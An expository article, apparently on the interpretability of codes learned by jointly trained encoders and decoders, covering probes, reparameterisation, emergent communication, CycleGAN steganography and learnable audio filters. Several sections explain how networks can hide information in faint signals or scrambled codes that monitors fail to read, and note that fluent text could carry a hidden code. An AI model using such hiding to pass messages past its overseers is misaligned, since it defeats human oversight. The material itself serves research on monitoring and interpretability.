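# Checking learned encoders that are trained jointly with their decoders

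## How encoders and decoders are trained together, and what it means to check the code

An encoder is a neural network that turns a raw input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, into an internal list of numbers called the code. A decoder is a second network that turns the code into an output, such as a copy of the input, a sentence, a label or a steering command. Many AI systems contain such a pair, and their builders usually train the two networks together, so that mistakes in the decoder's output lead to changes in the encoder as well. This training sets a target only for the output, so the code can take any form that suits the decoder. That makes it hard for people to check what information about the input the code holds.

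Write x for the input, z = E(x) for the code and ŷ = D(z) for the output. A loss function ℓ(ŷ, y) gives a single number for how far the output lies from the target y; in a system that has to rebuild its input, y is x itself. Training lowers the loss through many small changes to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside both networks, and the gradient gives the direction of each change. For the encoder's weights θ, the chain rule of calculus gives

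∂ℓ/∂θ = ∂ℓ/∂ŷ · ∂ŷ/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

The middle factor, which comes from the decoder, is the rate at which the output changes when the code changes. It scales every correction to the encoder. If a feature of the code has no effect on the output, the factor is zero for that feature, and this loss does not train the encoder to keep the feature, drop it or make it legible.

Several kinds of system share this design. Audio front ends replace the fixed filters at the start of a speech recogniser or sound classifier with learned ones. Neural codecs compress audio into a small code and rebuild the waveform from it. Vision and speech language models pass images or recordings to a language model, which answers in text. Context compressors turn a long document into a few vectors, which a language model receives instead of the document. Driving systems map camera images to a planned path or steering.

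### One image, from pixels to words

Suppose a vision language model has to caption a photograph of a church tower with clocks on it. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in a form that fits most models of this type. The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and outputs one vector (a row of numbers) per patch, written v₁, v₂, and so on. These vectors are the code. One encoder in the paper, a version of CLIP, takes images 336 pixels wide and cuts them into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors.

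The language model cannot take the vectors vᵢ directly, because its input is a row of word vectors, which have a different length and layout. A connector, here a small three-layer network, maps each vᵢ to a vector pᵢ of the right length. The system puts the pᵢ before the prompt's word vectors, and the language model processes the whole row much as it would process text.

The loss is the sum of −log p(yₜ) over the words yₜ of the correct caption, where p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave that word given the image and all earlier words. If the model gave a low probability to "clocks", a word in the caption, that word adds a large term to the loss. The gradient passes back through the layers of the language model to the pᵢ, through the connector to the vᵢ and, if the encoder's weights are trainable, into the encoder. In the default set-up of Krojer and colleagues, training updates only the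 connector. Researchers read codes on both sides of a connector, and the two readings can differ.

Large production models add complications. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one, so a single input vector represents four neighbouring positions. The model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them, through separate connectors, to the internal states of the language model's first three layers. The decoder therefore receives several codes for one image, and anyone who checks only the input layer will miss some of them.

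### Degrees of joint training

Encoders and decoders can be "trained together" to different degrees. In the fullest version, both networks start from random weights. Most neural codecs are trained this way, as the catalogue in *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) shows. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a conversational system with 276 billion parameters in which sound enters through a light embedding layer and images enter as patches of 40 × 40 pixels through a small network. The company trained all these parts from scratch along with the main model. Such a design leaves almost no separate encoder to inspect. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes that bringing images in early, as this design does, requires far more paired image and text data and can destabilise the language model at the start of training.

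More often, developers take an encoder that already works and tune it along with the decoder. Qwen3-VL's developers trained only the connector for the first 67 billion tokens (units of text or image data), keeping the encoder and language model frozen. They then trained all the weights for roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens. The *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an intermediate stage for SAIL-VL2, another vision language model, in which the encoder and connector were trained while the language model stayed frozen. For the purpose of checking, this still counts as joint training, because the decoder's errors changed the code even though the decoder's weights did not change.

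The arrangement that needs the least training freezes both networks and trains only a connector between them. Krojer and colleagues used it for their nine main models, and it is also a common recipe for speech language models, which Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) adopted in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*. The encoder's output stays exactly as it was before the language model was attached, and only the connector's translation of it is new. This arrangement is attractive for research on how codes work because it takes little compute and leaves fewer things to vary. It also gives the decoder the least chance to shape the code.

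*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues, 2026) describes a text generator in which an explicit number controls the degree of joint training. The generator produces text by removing noise from a continuous code in repeated steps, and its encoder is trained with two losses. One measures how well a decoder can recover the original text representation from the code, and the other measures how well the denoising network can clean the code. The losses conflict early in training because large values in the code make recovery easier, while small values make denoising trivial. The researchers therefore multiplied the denoising gradient entering the encoder by a coefficient that rose from about 0 to 1. At 0, the denoising network does not affect the code. They also placed a stop-gradient, which passes values forward but blocks corrections on the way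 back, in front of the part that picks the final words, so that its errors never reached the encoder. Understanding what shaped a code therefore requires knowing which losses had a path to the encoder, which a statement that the parts were trained jointly does not specify.

Findings can change with the training arrangement. Moumen and colleagues measured how many layers they could cut from a speech language model's decoder, with some repair training, before its transcripts became more than 25% worse in relative terms. They could cut 28.6% of the layers from a frozen 7-billion-parameter decoder, but only 17.9% when they also adapted the decoder to speech with LoRA, which adds small trainable components to the weights. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested image representations on three segmentation tasks, which ask a model to mark out the regions of an image. The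 best representations inside a multimodal model did worse than those of the same encoder without multimodal tuning. Krojer and colleagues could attach a fitting verbal description to about 60–85% of image vectors in most of their connector-only models, while the averages for six released models ranged from 33% to 86%. Those six differ in size, data and connector as well as in training, so the spread is a reason for caution about generalising, but it cannot be attributed to joint training alone.

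Readers cannot tell from benchmark scores which training arrangement a developer chose. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in stages, once with the vision encoder frozen throughout and once with it trainable throughout, and the two versions averaged 68.63% and 68.42% over six benchmarks. A direct comparison needs the weights from before and after the networks were trained together, and outsiders seldom have both. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) needed the language model in both states and had only three model families to choose from. The following sections therefore state the training arrangement in each study.

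### Continuous and quantised codes

A continuous code consists of vectors of real numbers, like the 576 vectors for the church tower. A quantised code consists of whole numbers, each pointing to an entry in a learned table called the codebook.

Discrete and continuous codes are closely related. In the notation of Mousavi and colleagues, the encoder of an audio codec first produces a continuous vector zₜ for each short slice of sound t. A quantiser then replaces zₜ with one or more indices, and the decoder receives the table entries they point to. Quantisation lets an observer collect every slice of audio that received index 417 and listen to them, whereas a continuous vector will almost never occur twice. But index 417 has no label, and nothing in the reconstruction loss requires it to stand for one sound.

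Quantised codes also differ in how their tables are learned. Most codecs in the catalogue learn the table jointly with the encoder and decoder. Others get it by running a clustering algorithm over the output of an already trained speech encoder, so the decoder has no influence on the entries.

### Four questions about a code

The commonest tool for inspecting a code is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the code, for instance whether a patch shows a clock. A probe's success is easy to over-read, because "checking the code" can mean any of four things:

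- Content: what information about the input does the code contain?
- Extraction: can an outsider get that information out in a form that a person or an automated monitor can inspect?
- Use: which part of the information changes the decoder's output?
- Guarantee: does a stated property hold for every input in a stated set, including those that nobody has tried?

A code can contain information that a particular reader cannot extract, just as an encrypted letter contains its whole message but is unreadable without the key. Information theory measures what a code Z contains about a property S as the mutual information I(Z; S), the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S. If a probe predicts S well on fresh data, some of this information is present, but a failed probe doesn't show that it is absent, because a different probe might extract it.

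A code can contain information that the decoder doesn't use, such as a speaker's accent. A speech encoder's code might be enough to tell a Welsh speaker from a New Zealander, while its decoder writes the same transcript for both. A probe could then extract the accent from the code even though the transcript does not depend on it. The parts of this example have been found in different models. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) classified four accents, including Welsh and New Zealand, from the encoder layers of a speech recogniser. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) found that linear probes could read accent deep inside two recognisers, although two of its eight speaker groups came from other corpora, so the probes may partly have picked up recording conditions. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested whether three speech language models could name the accent in 180 recordings of six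 accents. Two scored 16.7%, which is chance, and the best scored 25.0%. Yet two of the three transcribed every accent about equally well, with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%.

That is only suggestive. A model that cannot name an accent when asked may still give different advice to people who have it, and nobody showed that the codes of these three models contain the accent at all.

The evidence is firmer for tone of voice, which *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) traced through the same four audio language models from encoder to answer. The recordings had the same speaker saying matched or nearly matched words in different tones, such as a question and a statement. In three of the models, linear probes on the vectors passed to the language model identified the emotion in 69–92% of clips and distinguished questions from statements in 71–81%, well above the scores for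 the same networks with random weights. The correct category could also be read from late layers of the language model in eight of the eleven combinations of model and contrast tested. Yet in seven of the eleven, the models relied less on the tone in the audio than on a written note about it in a transcript. Editing the internal state along the direction for a given tone shifted the answers as predicted, but it pushed right and wrong answers alike towards one category.

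The fourth model, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, shows why the questions need separate tests. On one emotion corpus, probes found little information about emotion at any depth of its encoder, and they did worse than probes on a random network. A user would see all four models give answers that don't reflect the speaker's mood, but in Phi-4 the information was largely missing from the code, so using the code better would not recover it.

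Whether the information in a code gets used depends as much on the decoder as on the code. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) asked Ultravox, a speech language model, to pick one of six emotions for each recording. Its accuracy was 17.3%, about chance level, while a probe on its last layer reached 55.7%. Billa then trained small additions to the language model on emotion labels, leaving the encoder and connector unchanged, and accuracy rose to 61.8%. The code for each recording was identical before and after. This result covers one model and one corpus, but it shows that further tuning can make a decoder use information it previously ignored. A monitor that skipped accent or emotion because a test found that the decoder ignored them would have to repeat that test after every update.

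Vision models show similar gaps. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, could read the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers of three models, but it had little effect on the output there. Only changes to the last layers shifted the answer. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced which image vectors drive an answer and found that influential ones often lie outside the region the question is about. In the church tower example, a probe may therefore find "clock" in the patch with the clock even though the word in the caption depends more on a patch of sky or wall.

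All of these results are averages over test recordings and images. A probe that is right on 92% of clips is wrong on 8%, and an intervention that changes the answer in every case tried may fail on the next. A guarantee would state, for example, that the transcript stays the same for every recording that differs from a given one by noise below a stated level. A single counterexample found in testing can refute this, but establishing it for a continuous range of inputs takes a proof about the networks.

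## Why joint training can produce a code only the decoder reads

For any encoder and decoder there are endlessly many other pairs that give the same outputs through different codes. Let T be an invertible map on codes, which means that a second map, T⁻¹, exactly undoes it. Attach T to the end of the encoder E and T⁻¹ to the start of the decoder D. The new pair is E′ = T ∘ E and D′ = D ∘ T⁻¹, where ∘ means that the map on the right acts first. For every input x,

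D′(E′(x)) = D(T⁻¹(T(E(x)))) = D(E(x))

Both encoder-decoder pairs give the same output for every input, so a loss that depends only on the output has the same value for both, even though one code may be easy to read and the other scrambled. Yang (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling*, applies this argument to audio codecs, where good reconstruction does not determine which coordinates the code uses.

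### Speed and distance, rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose the encoder of a driving system outputs two numbers, the car's speed v in metres per second and the distance d in metres to a stopped car ahead. The decoder divides d by v to get the time left and brakes if it is under two seconds. At v = 20 and d = 30 the time left is 1.5 seconds, so the car brakes. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

a = (v − d)/√2, b = (v + d)/√2

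The code (20, 30) becomes (−7.07, 35.36). The new decoder rotates it back, using v = (a + b)/√2 and d = (b − a)/√2, and then brakes exactly as before. A person who watches only the first number learns much less from it than before, because it is −7.07 both at 20 m/s with 30 metres to go and at 5 m/s with 15 metres to go. In the second case there are three seconds left and no need to brake.

The rotation adds no parameters to either network. If the encoder ends by multiplying by a matrix A and the decoder begins by multiplying by a matrix B, then replacing A with RA and B with BR⁻¹, where R is the rotation, leaves the matrix sizes unchanged. Any other invertible matrix would work as well as R, and almost all of them mix every coordinate into every other.

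Anyone who has labels can easily undo a mixture like this. Two noise-free examples with known speed and distance are enough to solve for the four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, and a linear probe does the same with noisy data. But the argument also holds for a non-linear T, which can be far harder to undo.

For a quantised code, the simplest version of T is a relabelling. Shuffling the K entries of the codebook and having the encoder output the new indices leaves every decoder output unchanged. There are K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 ways to do this, which is 6 for three entries and a 2,640-digit number for 1,024 entries, the codebook size in the audio codecs EnCodec and DAC. Relabelling hinders an observer less than that number suggests, because slices of sound that shared an index before still share one afterwards. The code is harder to read when the sounds that share an index have nothing nameable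 in common.

### What can favour one version over another

Training is more likely to produce some versions of the code than others, even when their loss is equal. Each network has to compute its half of the map in addition to its ordinary work. A rotation fits into matrices the networks already have, while a map that scrambled codes like a cipher would take up many layers in both without lowering the loss. This suggests that training will probably mix the coordinates and is unlikely to produce something that looks like deliberate encryption.

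Regularisation, an extra penalty that developers put on the weights or the code, can break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of the more readable code. A penalty on the sum of squares is 20² + 30² = 1,300 for both the original and the rotated code, so it doesn't break the tie. A penalty on the sum of absolute values, a common way to push many coordinates towards zero, is 50 for the original code and 42.4 for the rotated one, so in this example it favours the code that mixes speed with distance.

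Freezing the decoder removes much more of the freedom. If D cannot change, inserting T changes the output, except where D responds to both codes in the same way. The encoder then has to produce a format the decoder already accepts, and the code is about as readable as that format. This may partly explain why Krojer and colleagues could find fitting verbal descriptions for so many image vectors in models with a frozen language model.

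Labels are the most direct way to fix what a coordinate represents. Adding (z₁ − v)² to the loss ties the first coordinate to speed, v, so a rotated code has a higher loss. However, this term doesn't constrain the unlabelled coordinates, and even a labelled coordinate can carry extra information in its exact value, a problem called leakage.

### The disentanglement theorem

Many researchers have looked for "disentangled" codes, in which a change to one underlying factor of the data, such as speed or distance, changes one coordinate. A popular way to seek them without labels is to add a penalty for statistical dependence between coordinates to the loss, on the assumption that the true factors vary independently. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence is not enough to recover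 the true factors.

Their theorem concerns factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d > 1, whose probability density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). There are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the range of z onto itself with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j almost everywhere, so every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

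If the factors follow identical bell curves, the 45-degree rotation is such a map. For other distributions, one can stretch each coordinate into a bell curve, rotate, and reverse the stretching.

The same distribution of images can come from factors z or from factors f(z), if the rest of the generating process is adjusted to match. A method that uses only images must return the same code in both cases, and a code that separates the factors in one case mixes those in the other.

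The theorem assumes that the method has no labels, that the factors are independent, and that nothing restricts the models or the data. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors. They also stressed that real data may have structure that a method with suitable built-in assumptions could exploit, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice. It also does not limit someone who trains a probe with labels.

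Their experiments suggest that the methods of the time lacked the right assumptions. They trained more than 12,000 models, running six methods at six penalty strengths with 50 random starts each on seven sets of simple images. The random start and the penalty strength mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-separated models without labels. The penalties removed correlation from the noisy samples that the encoder draws during training. But users normally take the average of those samples as the code, and the dependence between the coordinates of that average mostly grew as the penalty got stronger.

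### Networks that could signal about noise

Research on emergent communication offers an early experimental case. In a referential game, a sender network takes an image and emits a symbol, and a receiver network uses the symbol to pick that image out of a set. The sender works as an encoder with a quantised code and the receiver as its decoder, although the decoder also has the candidate images as input. Both learn only from the game's outcome. Lazaridou and Baroni's 2020 survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, reported that such networks often succeed with "very opaque codes".

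Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, used a pretrained image recogniser to turn photographs of 463 concepts, such as beavers and bayonets, into vectors. The sender received two images of different concepts, one marked as the target, and chose one of 100 symbols. The receiver got the symbol and the same two images in random order. The networks could have used one symbol for beavers and another for bayonets.

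Bouchacourt and Baroni computed the similarity of every pair of test images inside the sender, inside the receiver and in the input vectors, then correlated the three sets of similarities. In the 96 of 100 runs where training succeeded, the correlation between sender and receiver averaged 0.98, but each network's correlation with the input was only 0.33. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender. In the four failed runs, both networks' similarities stayed closer to those in the input.

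Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the images with random noise, without further training. The receiver still picked the right item 95% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It still scored 87% on noise in a harder version of the game, where the two networks had trained on different photographs of the same concepts. For more than 99% of noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target. The symbols apparently described a comparison between the two inputs rather than the objects in them.

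The task could be solved without symbols that name objects. Lazaridou and Baroni pointed out that comparing average brightness in patches of the two images might need as few as two symbols. An observer who tried to build a dictionary from the photographs that prompted each symbol would be looking for names for objects, which the code may not contain.

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift away from the images with a more recent image encoder, DINOv2. They then added a penalty that grew whenever sender, receiver and input disagreed about which images were similar. This stopped the drift, and the networks played the game about as well as those trained without the penalty, even though their codes related to the images very differently. This is roughly what we would expect from the reparameterisation argument.

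### A photograph hidden in a map

The symbols in these games looked foreign, but a code can also look familiar and carry information in details that a person would overlook. CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched examples, trains one network, F, to turn aerial photographs into maps and another, G, to turn maps into photographs. Discriminators, which are networks trained to tell real images from generated ones, push the outputs to look genuine. A further loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, penalises any difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction from the map. F is therefore an encoder, G is its decoder and the map is the code.

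In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained such a system for 500 epochs (passes over the data) on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. Many different photographs can match the same map, since a street map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Yet G restored details that were not visible in the map, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey. When the researchers increased the maps' contrast, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank.

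Adding noise to the maps revealed where the information was. Fine-grained noise with a standard deviation of 3/256 of the brightness range, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine pattern, not in the roads and buildings that a person would look at.

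In another test, they edited a tree into a photograph at two different places and recorded how the map changed each time. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees. Adding either change to the map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree. The pattern's meaning depended on the rest of the map, so someone who had found the signal could not simply list what each piece of it stood for.

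Joint training seems to have strengthened the effect. Chu and colleagues could make G produce a photograph of their choice by adding a small, invisible change to almost any map, and the change they needed shrank as training went on. G had become more sensitive to the kind of signal F was producing. Text could have the same problem, since a fluent description could carry a hidden code.

Disturbing the code during training does not necessarily prevent a hidden signal, even though JPEG compression wiped one out after training. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, tried something similar on networks that edit photographs of faces. One such network, StarGAN, lost a person's wrinkles and moles when it added glasses, but restored nearly all of them when it removed the glasses. Gao and colleagues blurred, flipped and rotated the edited images during training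 to spoil any hidden signal, but found that the network still met the round-trip requirement by hiding information. They gave no figures for this trial, so it is unclear how much the disturbances reduced the signal. A plausible explanation is that compression applied only after training damages a signal that was not trained to withstand it, whereas networks trained with a disturbance can adapt to it.

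Their solution was to give the last stages of the network direct access to the fine detail of the input, and to add a discriminator that checked whether the edited face had realistic detail. Wrinkles could then be visible in the output, so training put less pressure on the network to hide them.

### The "private language" of an audio codec

In a paper marked as preliminary, Yang describes a subtler form of the problem in neural audio codecs, where the code may become a "private language" of the decoder. A codec's encoder only has to send what its own decoder cannot infer. If the decoder fills in regular vibrations or plausible detail well, the encoder can leave those out and spread the remaining information over many tokens, in any arrangement that decoder handles well.

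The argument compares two training goals. A codec trained only for reconstruction minimises the average of ρ(x, D(E(x))), where ρ measures the audible difference between the original and the copy. If a second model also has to learn to predict the code, the goal becomes

average of ρ(x, D(E(x))) + λ · L(E(x))

where L is the second model's loss and λ sets its weight. The encoder that is best for the first goal need not be best for the second.

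Yang's main example is speech generation with tokens from SoundStream, an early neural codec. Models trained to continue a recording from these tokens alone produced speech that sounded right from moment to moment but did not stay linguistically coherent. Reconstruction tests could not have revealed this because they give the decoder the correct tokens. AudioLM, a later system, first predicted tokens from a separate speech encoder that made linguistic content easier to access, then generated SoundStream tokens to match.

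Yang claims that the linguistic information in the tokens may be spread out so that a linear probe or a transformer of limited size fails to extract it. Yang does not claim that the tokens lack this information, which the decoder needs to rebuild intelligible speech. Yang also leaves open whether some codecs trained only for reconstruction avoid the problem. The paper reviews existing systems and reports no new experiment, and the outside model it discusses is a generator. It is reasonable to infer that a monitor would have similar trouble, but that needs its own test.

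### Do separately trained networks agree anyway?

Most of this freedom would not matter in practice if networks tended to learn the same code however they were trained. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even across images and text.

The strongest practical support comes from translating between codes. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating between text embedding models, which are encoders that turn a passage into one vector. Vec2vec is given vectors from two such encoders, computed from different passages, with no information about which vectors belong together. It learns small networks that map vectors from each encoder into a shared space and out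 again. The networks are trained so that a discriminator cannot distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, vectors return to their starting point after a round trip, and translation preserves the similarities between vectors.

When vectors were translated between encoders built on different base networks, the correct match was the nearest of 8,192 candidates for 82–100% of them. Without translation, it was the nearest for about 0%. In these cases, the hidden map between the two codes was regular enough to find without any matched pairs.

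The success has limits. The same kind of pairing had a match rate of 1–60% on medical records, which are far from the training text, and translation to or from CLIP, which had also trained on images, had a match rate of 0–72%. Training was unstable enough that the researchers kept the best of several runs, and removing any one of the loss terms that they tested reduced the match rate to 0%. Developers train text embedding models to place passages with similar meanings close together, so the loss directly shapes how the code is arranged. A codec trained only for reconstruction has no such loss term, and its code may be harder to translate.

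Researchers dispute how far convergence goes in general. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, agreement on the overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement on which items are close neighbours remained.

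*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that the comparison mixed up two questions, since the neighbour measure ignores exact distances and the global measures do not. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores them. It links all items in each model by the shortest possible network and counts the links that the models share. Agreement on these links also survived the correction, but it weakened as the researchers required closer agreement on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction itself may have removed the global trend, because it uses the best score over all layers, but leaves the question open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters agree mainly in how they process their input, and that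 networks with random weights look even more alike than trained ones.

Even full agreement on these measures would only partly solve the reader's problem. Rotating the speed-and-distance code preserves the distances between codes and which codes are neighbours, so the readable and rotated versions would match perfectly on these measures. Convergence could still let people reuse work, because someone who has learned to read one encoder's code may be able to translate another encoder's code and read it with the same tools.

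### A partly interpretable code from joint training

By the reparameterisation argument, training need not produce a readable code, though it sometimes can. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, returned to the referential game with networks trained entirely from random weights. They used 2,048 symbols and 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The receiver had to find the target among 128 images, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time.

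In half of their versions, sender and receiver saw differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the target. The results for both set-ups, each with separate and with shared image-processing networks, were:

| Training images | Image networks | Success on photographs | Success on noise | Match between symbols and categories (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
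| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | No better than chance |
| Altered copies | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered copies | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

With altered copies, the networks could no longer communicate about noise, and their symbols matched the human categories about as well as clusters computed from a standard image encoder's features (0.59). Some frequent symbols stood for subjects such as birds on branches or dogs indoors, while others grouped images that were only loosely similar. The match score ignores how the symbols are numbered, so a person would still have to look at examples to learn what each one means. Dessì and colleagues did not test whether people could use the code.

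The difference between the tasks may explain why altering images helped here but failed in the face-editing work. Gao and colleagues disturbed the edited image after the encoder had produced it, but the loss still penalized any missing wrinkle of the original, so the encoder still had to pass that detail on. Dessì and colleagues altered the images that the two networks received, so exact pixel values were no longer useful for finding the target. This made the code more readable but lowered success on ordinary photographs by about ten percentage points.

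## Encoders whose learned settings can be inspected directly

Developers can remove most of the freedom to rotate or scramble a code by restricting the encoder to a form in which each learned number has a known meaning, such as a frequency in hertz.

Audio is a natural place to try this because engineers already have a good hand-made encoder, the mel filterbank. It splits sound into a few dozen frequency bands, spaced to match human pitch perception, and records the logarithm of the energy in each band, typically every 10 milliseconds. In a learnable front end, training adjusts the filters, and the network behind them, usually a classifier, acts as the decoder.

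Filters trained without restrictions become hard to interpret. *LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) gave each of 40 filters 401 freely adjustable coefficients, initially set to approximate mel filters. After training, the filters responded in sharp spikes spread widely across the frequency range. The bank has 16,040 learned coefficients, none of which can be interpreted on its own.

### Filters in hertz

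SincNet, which Ravanelli and Bengio introduced in 2018, gives each filter only two learned numbers, a lower cut-off f₁ and an upper cut-off f₂. Yadav and Zeghidour (2022), in *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, write the filter's value at sample n as

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

The first term passes every frequency below f₂, and the second removes those below f₁. The cut-offs are fractions of the sampling rate, so at 16,000 samples per second a filter with f₁ = 0.05 and f₂ = 0.075 passes the band from 800 to 1,200 Hz. The band's edges would be perfectly sharp only if the filter were infinitely long. Real filters stop after a few hundred samples and need smoothing at their ends.

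LEAF uses Gabor filters, which are waves that swell and fade along a bell curve:

φ(t) = e^(i2πηt) · 1/(√(2π)σ) · e^(−t²/(2σ²))

Here η sets the pitch of the wave and σ sets how many samples it lasts. The filter's frequency response is also a bell curve. Its centre in hertz is η times the sampling rate, and its standard deviation is the sampling rate divided by 2πσ. At 16,000 samples per second, η = 0.0625 and σ = 25.5 give a centre of 1,000 Hz and a standard deviation of about 100 Hz, so the filter blocks almost all of a 2,000 Hz tone. Zeghidour and colleagues give the bandwidth as 1/σ, without the 2π, so converting their figure to hertz gives a band about six times too wide.

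LEAF then squares the size of each filter's output to get the energy in the band, averages it over a short window of learned width, and keeps one value every 10 milliseconds. The last step compresses the energy E(t) with four more learned numbers per band:

y(t) = (E(t)/(ε + M(t))^α + δ)^r − δ^r, with M(t) = (1 − s)M(t−1) + sE(t)

M is a running average of the band's recent energy, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the common starting values α = 0.96, s = 0.04, δ = 2 and r = 0.5, a steady tone with energy 1 gives an output of 0.32, and one with 10,000 times the energy gives only 0.44. But if the energy jumps from 1 to 100, the output reaches about 3.4 at that moment. The numbers in the code therefore reflect sudden changes more than loudness, and a person who read only the centre frequencies would misinterpret those numbers.

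In total, LEAF learns seven numbers per filter, or 280 for a bank of 40 filters. The classifier that receives its output is harder to inspect. Yadav and Zeghidour used one with about 4 million weights. LEAF's settings show which sounds can reach the classifier, but not which ones affect its answer.

### How far training moves the filters

Zeghidour and colleagues reported that LEAF outperformed mel filterbanks across eight tasks covering speech, music, animal sounds and other audio. Researchers later examined how much the filters had learned.

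Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, trained LEAF's filters to detect speech in noise and to identify 397 bird species. They used four starting positions for the filters. Two followed the mel and Bark scales of human hearing, one used equally spaced filters of constant width, and one was random. Birds call mostly between about 800 and 8,000 Hz, while most of the energy in speech lies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, so useful filters for the two tasks should differ. They measured how far each filter moved with the Jensen-Shannon distance between its frequency responses before and after training, which is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that do not overlap. They also trained versions with the filters fixed at their starting values.

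| Starting position | Mean movement, speech | Mean movement, birds | Speech F1 score, fixed → learned | Bird accuracy, fixed → learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spacing | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.841 → 0.862 | 71.6% → 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.826 → 0.858 | 71.4% → 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.834 → 0.860 | 70.8% → 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.802 → 0.807 | 68.1% → 71.5% |

Learning helped a little in every row, but the filters mostly kept their initial overall arrangement. Only the random bank trained on birds drifted towards equal spacing. Even the distances for the mel start somewhat overstate the change, because a small shift in a narrow low-frequency filter counts as a large one.

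Anderson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck close to wherever it begins, because the filters stayed near the other starting positions as well as the mel scale. They doubt that the filters stayed near the mel scale because it already suited the task. If training worked as intended, all four banks would have reached similar scores. On a second measure of speech detection, the area under the ROC curve, an ordinary mel spectrogram scored 0.881, above every version of LEAF.

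Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022), in *EfficientLEAF*, had already questioned the benefit of learned filters. They built a version of LEAF that needed about 3% of the computation, and compared both with fixed mel filters on six tasks. LEAF was better than the fixed filters at identifying languages (91.5% against 85.6%) and worse at recognising emotions (50.2% against 58.8%), but the compression step also differed in those comparisons. With the same kind of compression, the learned filters in two versions of the faster design scored between 1.7 percentage points below and 3.0 points above the fixed ones. The centre frequencies and bandwidths again stayed near their initial values. Raising the front end's learning rate moved some of its settings but lowered accuracy.

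The training goal seems to affect which filters LEAF learns. Yadav and Zeghidour trained it without labels, to recognise which audio segments came from the same recording. The filters moved much further from the mel scale than in training with labels, and those that started at random ended up almost equally spaced. A simple classifier using the resulting code recognised spoken commands with 75.0% accuracy from a mel start and 76.1% from one of the random starts, compared with 61.2% for fixed mel filters. Most of that gain came from the compression step, since the same two versions scored 57.4% and 62.5% when compression was fixed.

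These filters remained readable in hertz after moving a long way, because their restricted form guarantees it. In training with labels, however, LEAF's settings mostly reflect the scale that the developers chose. Those settings may look sensible because training changed them little, so they are weak evidence that joint training finds an encoder people can understand. Comparing the settings before and after training is an easy way to check how much they changed.

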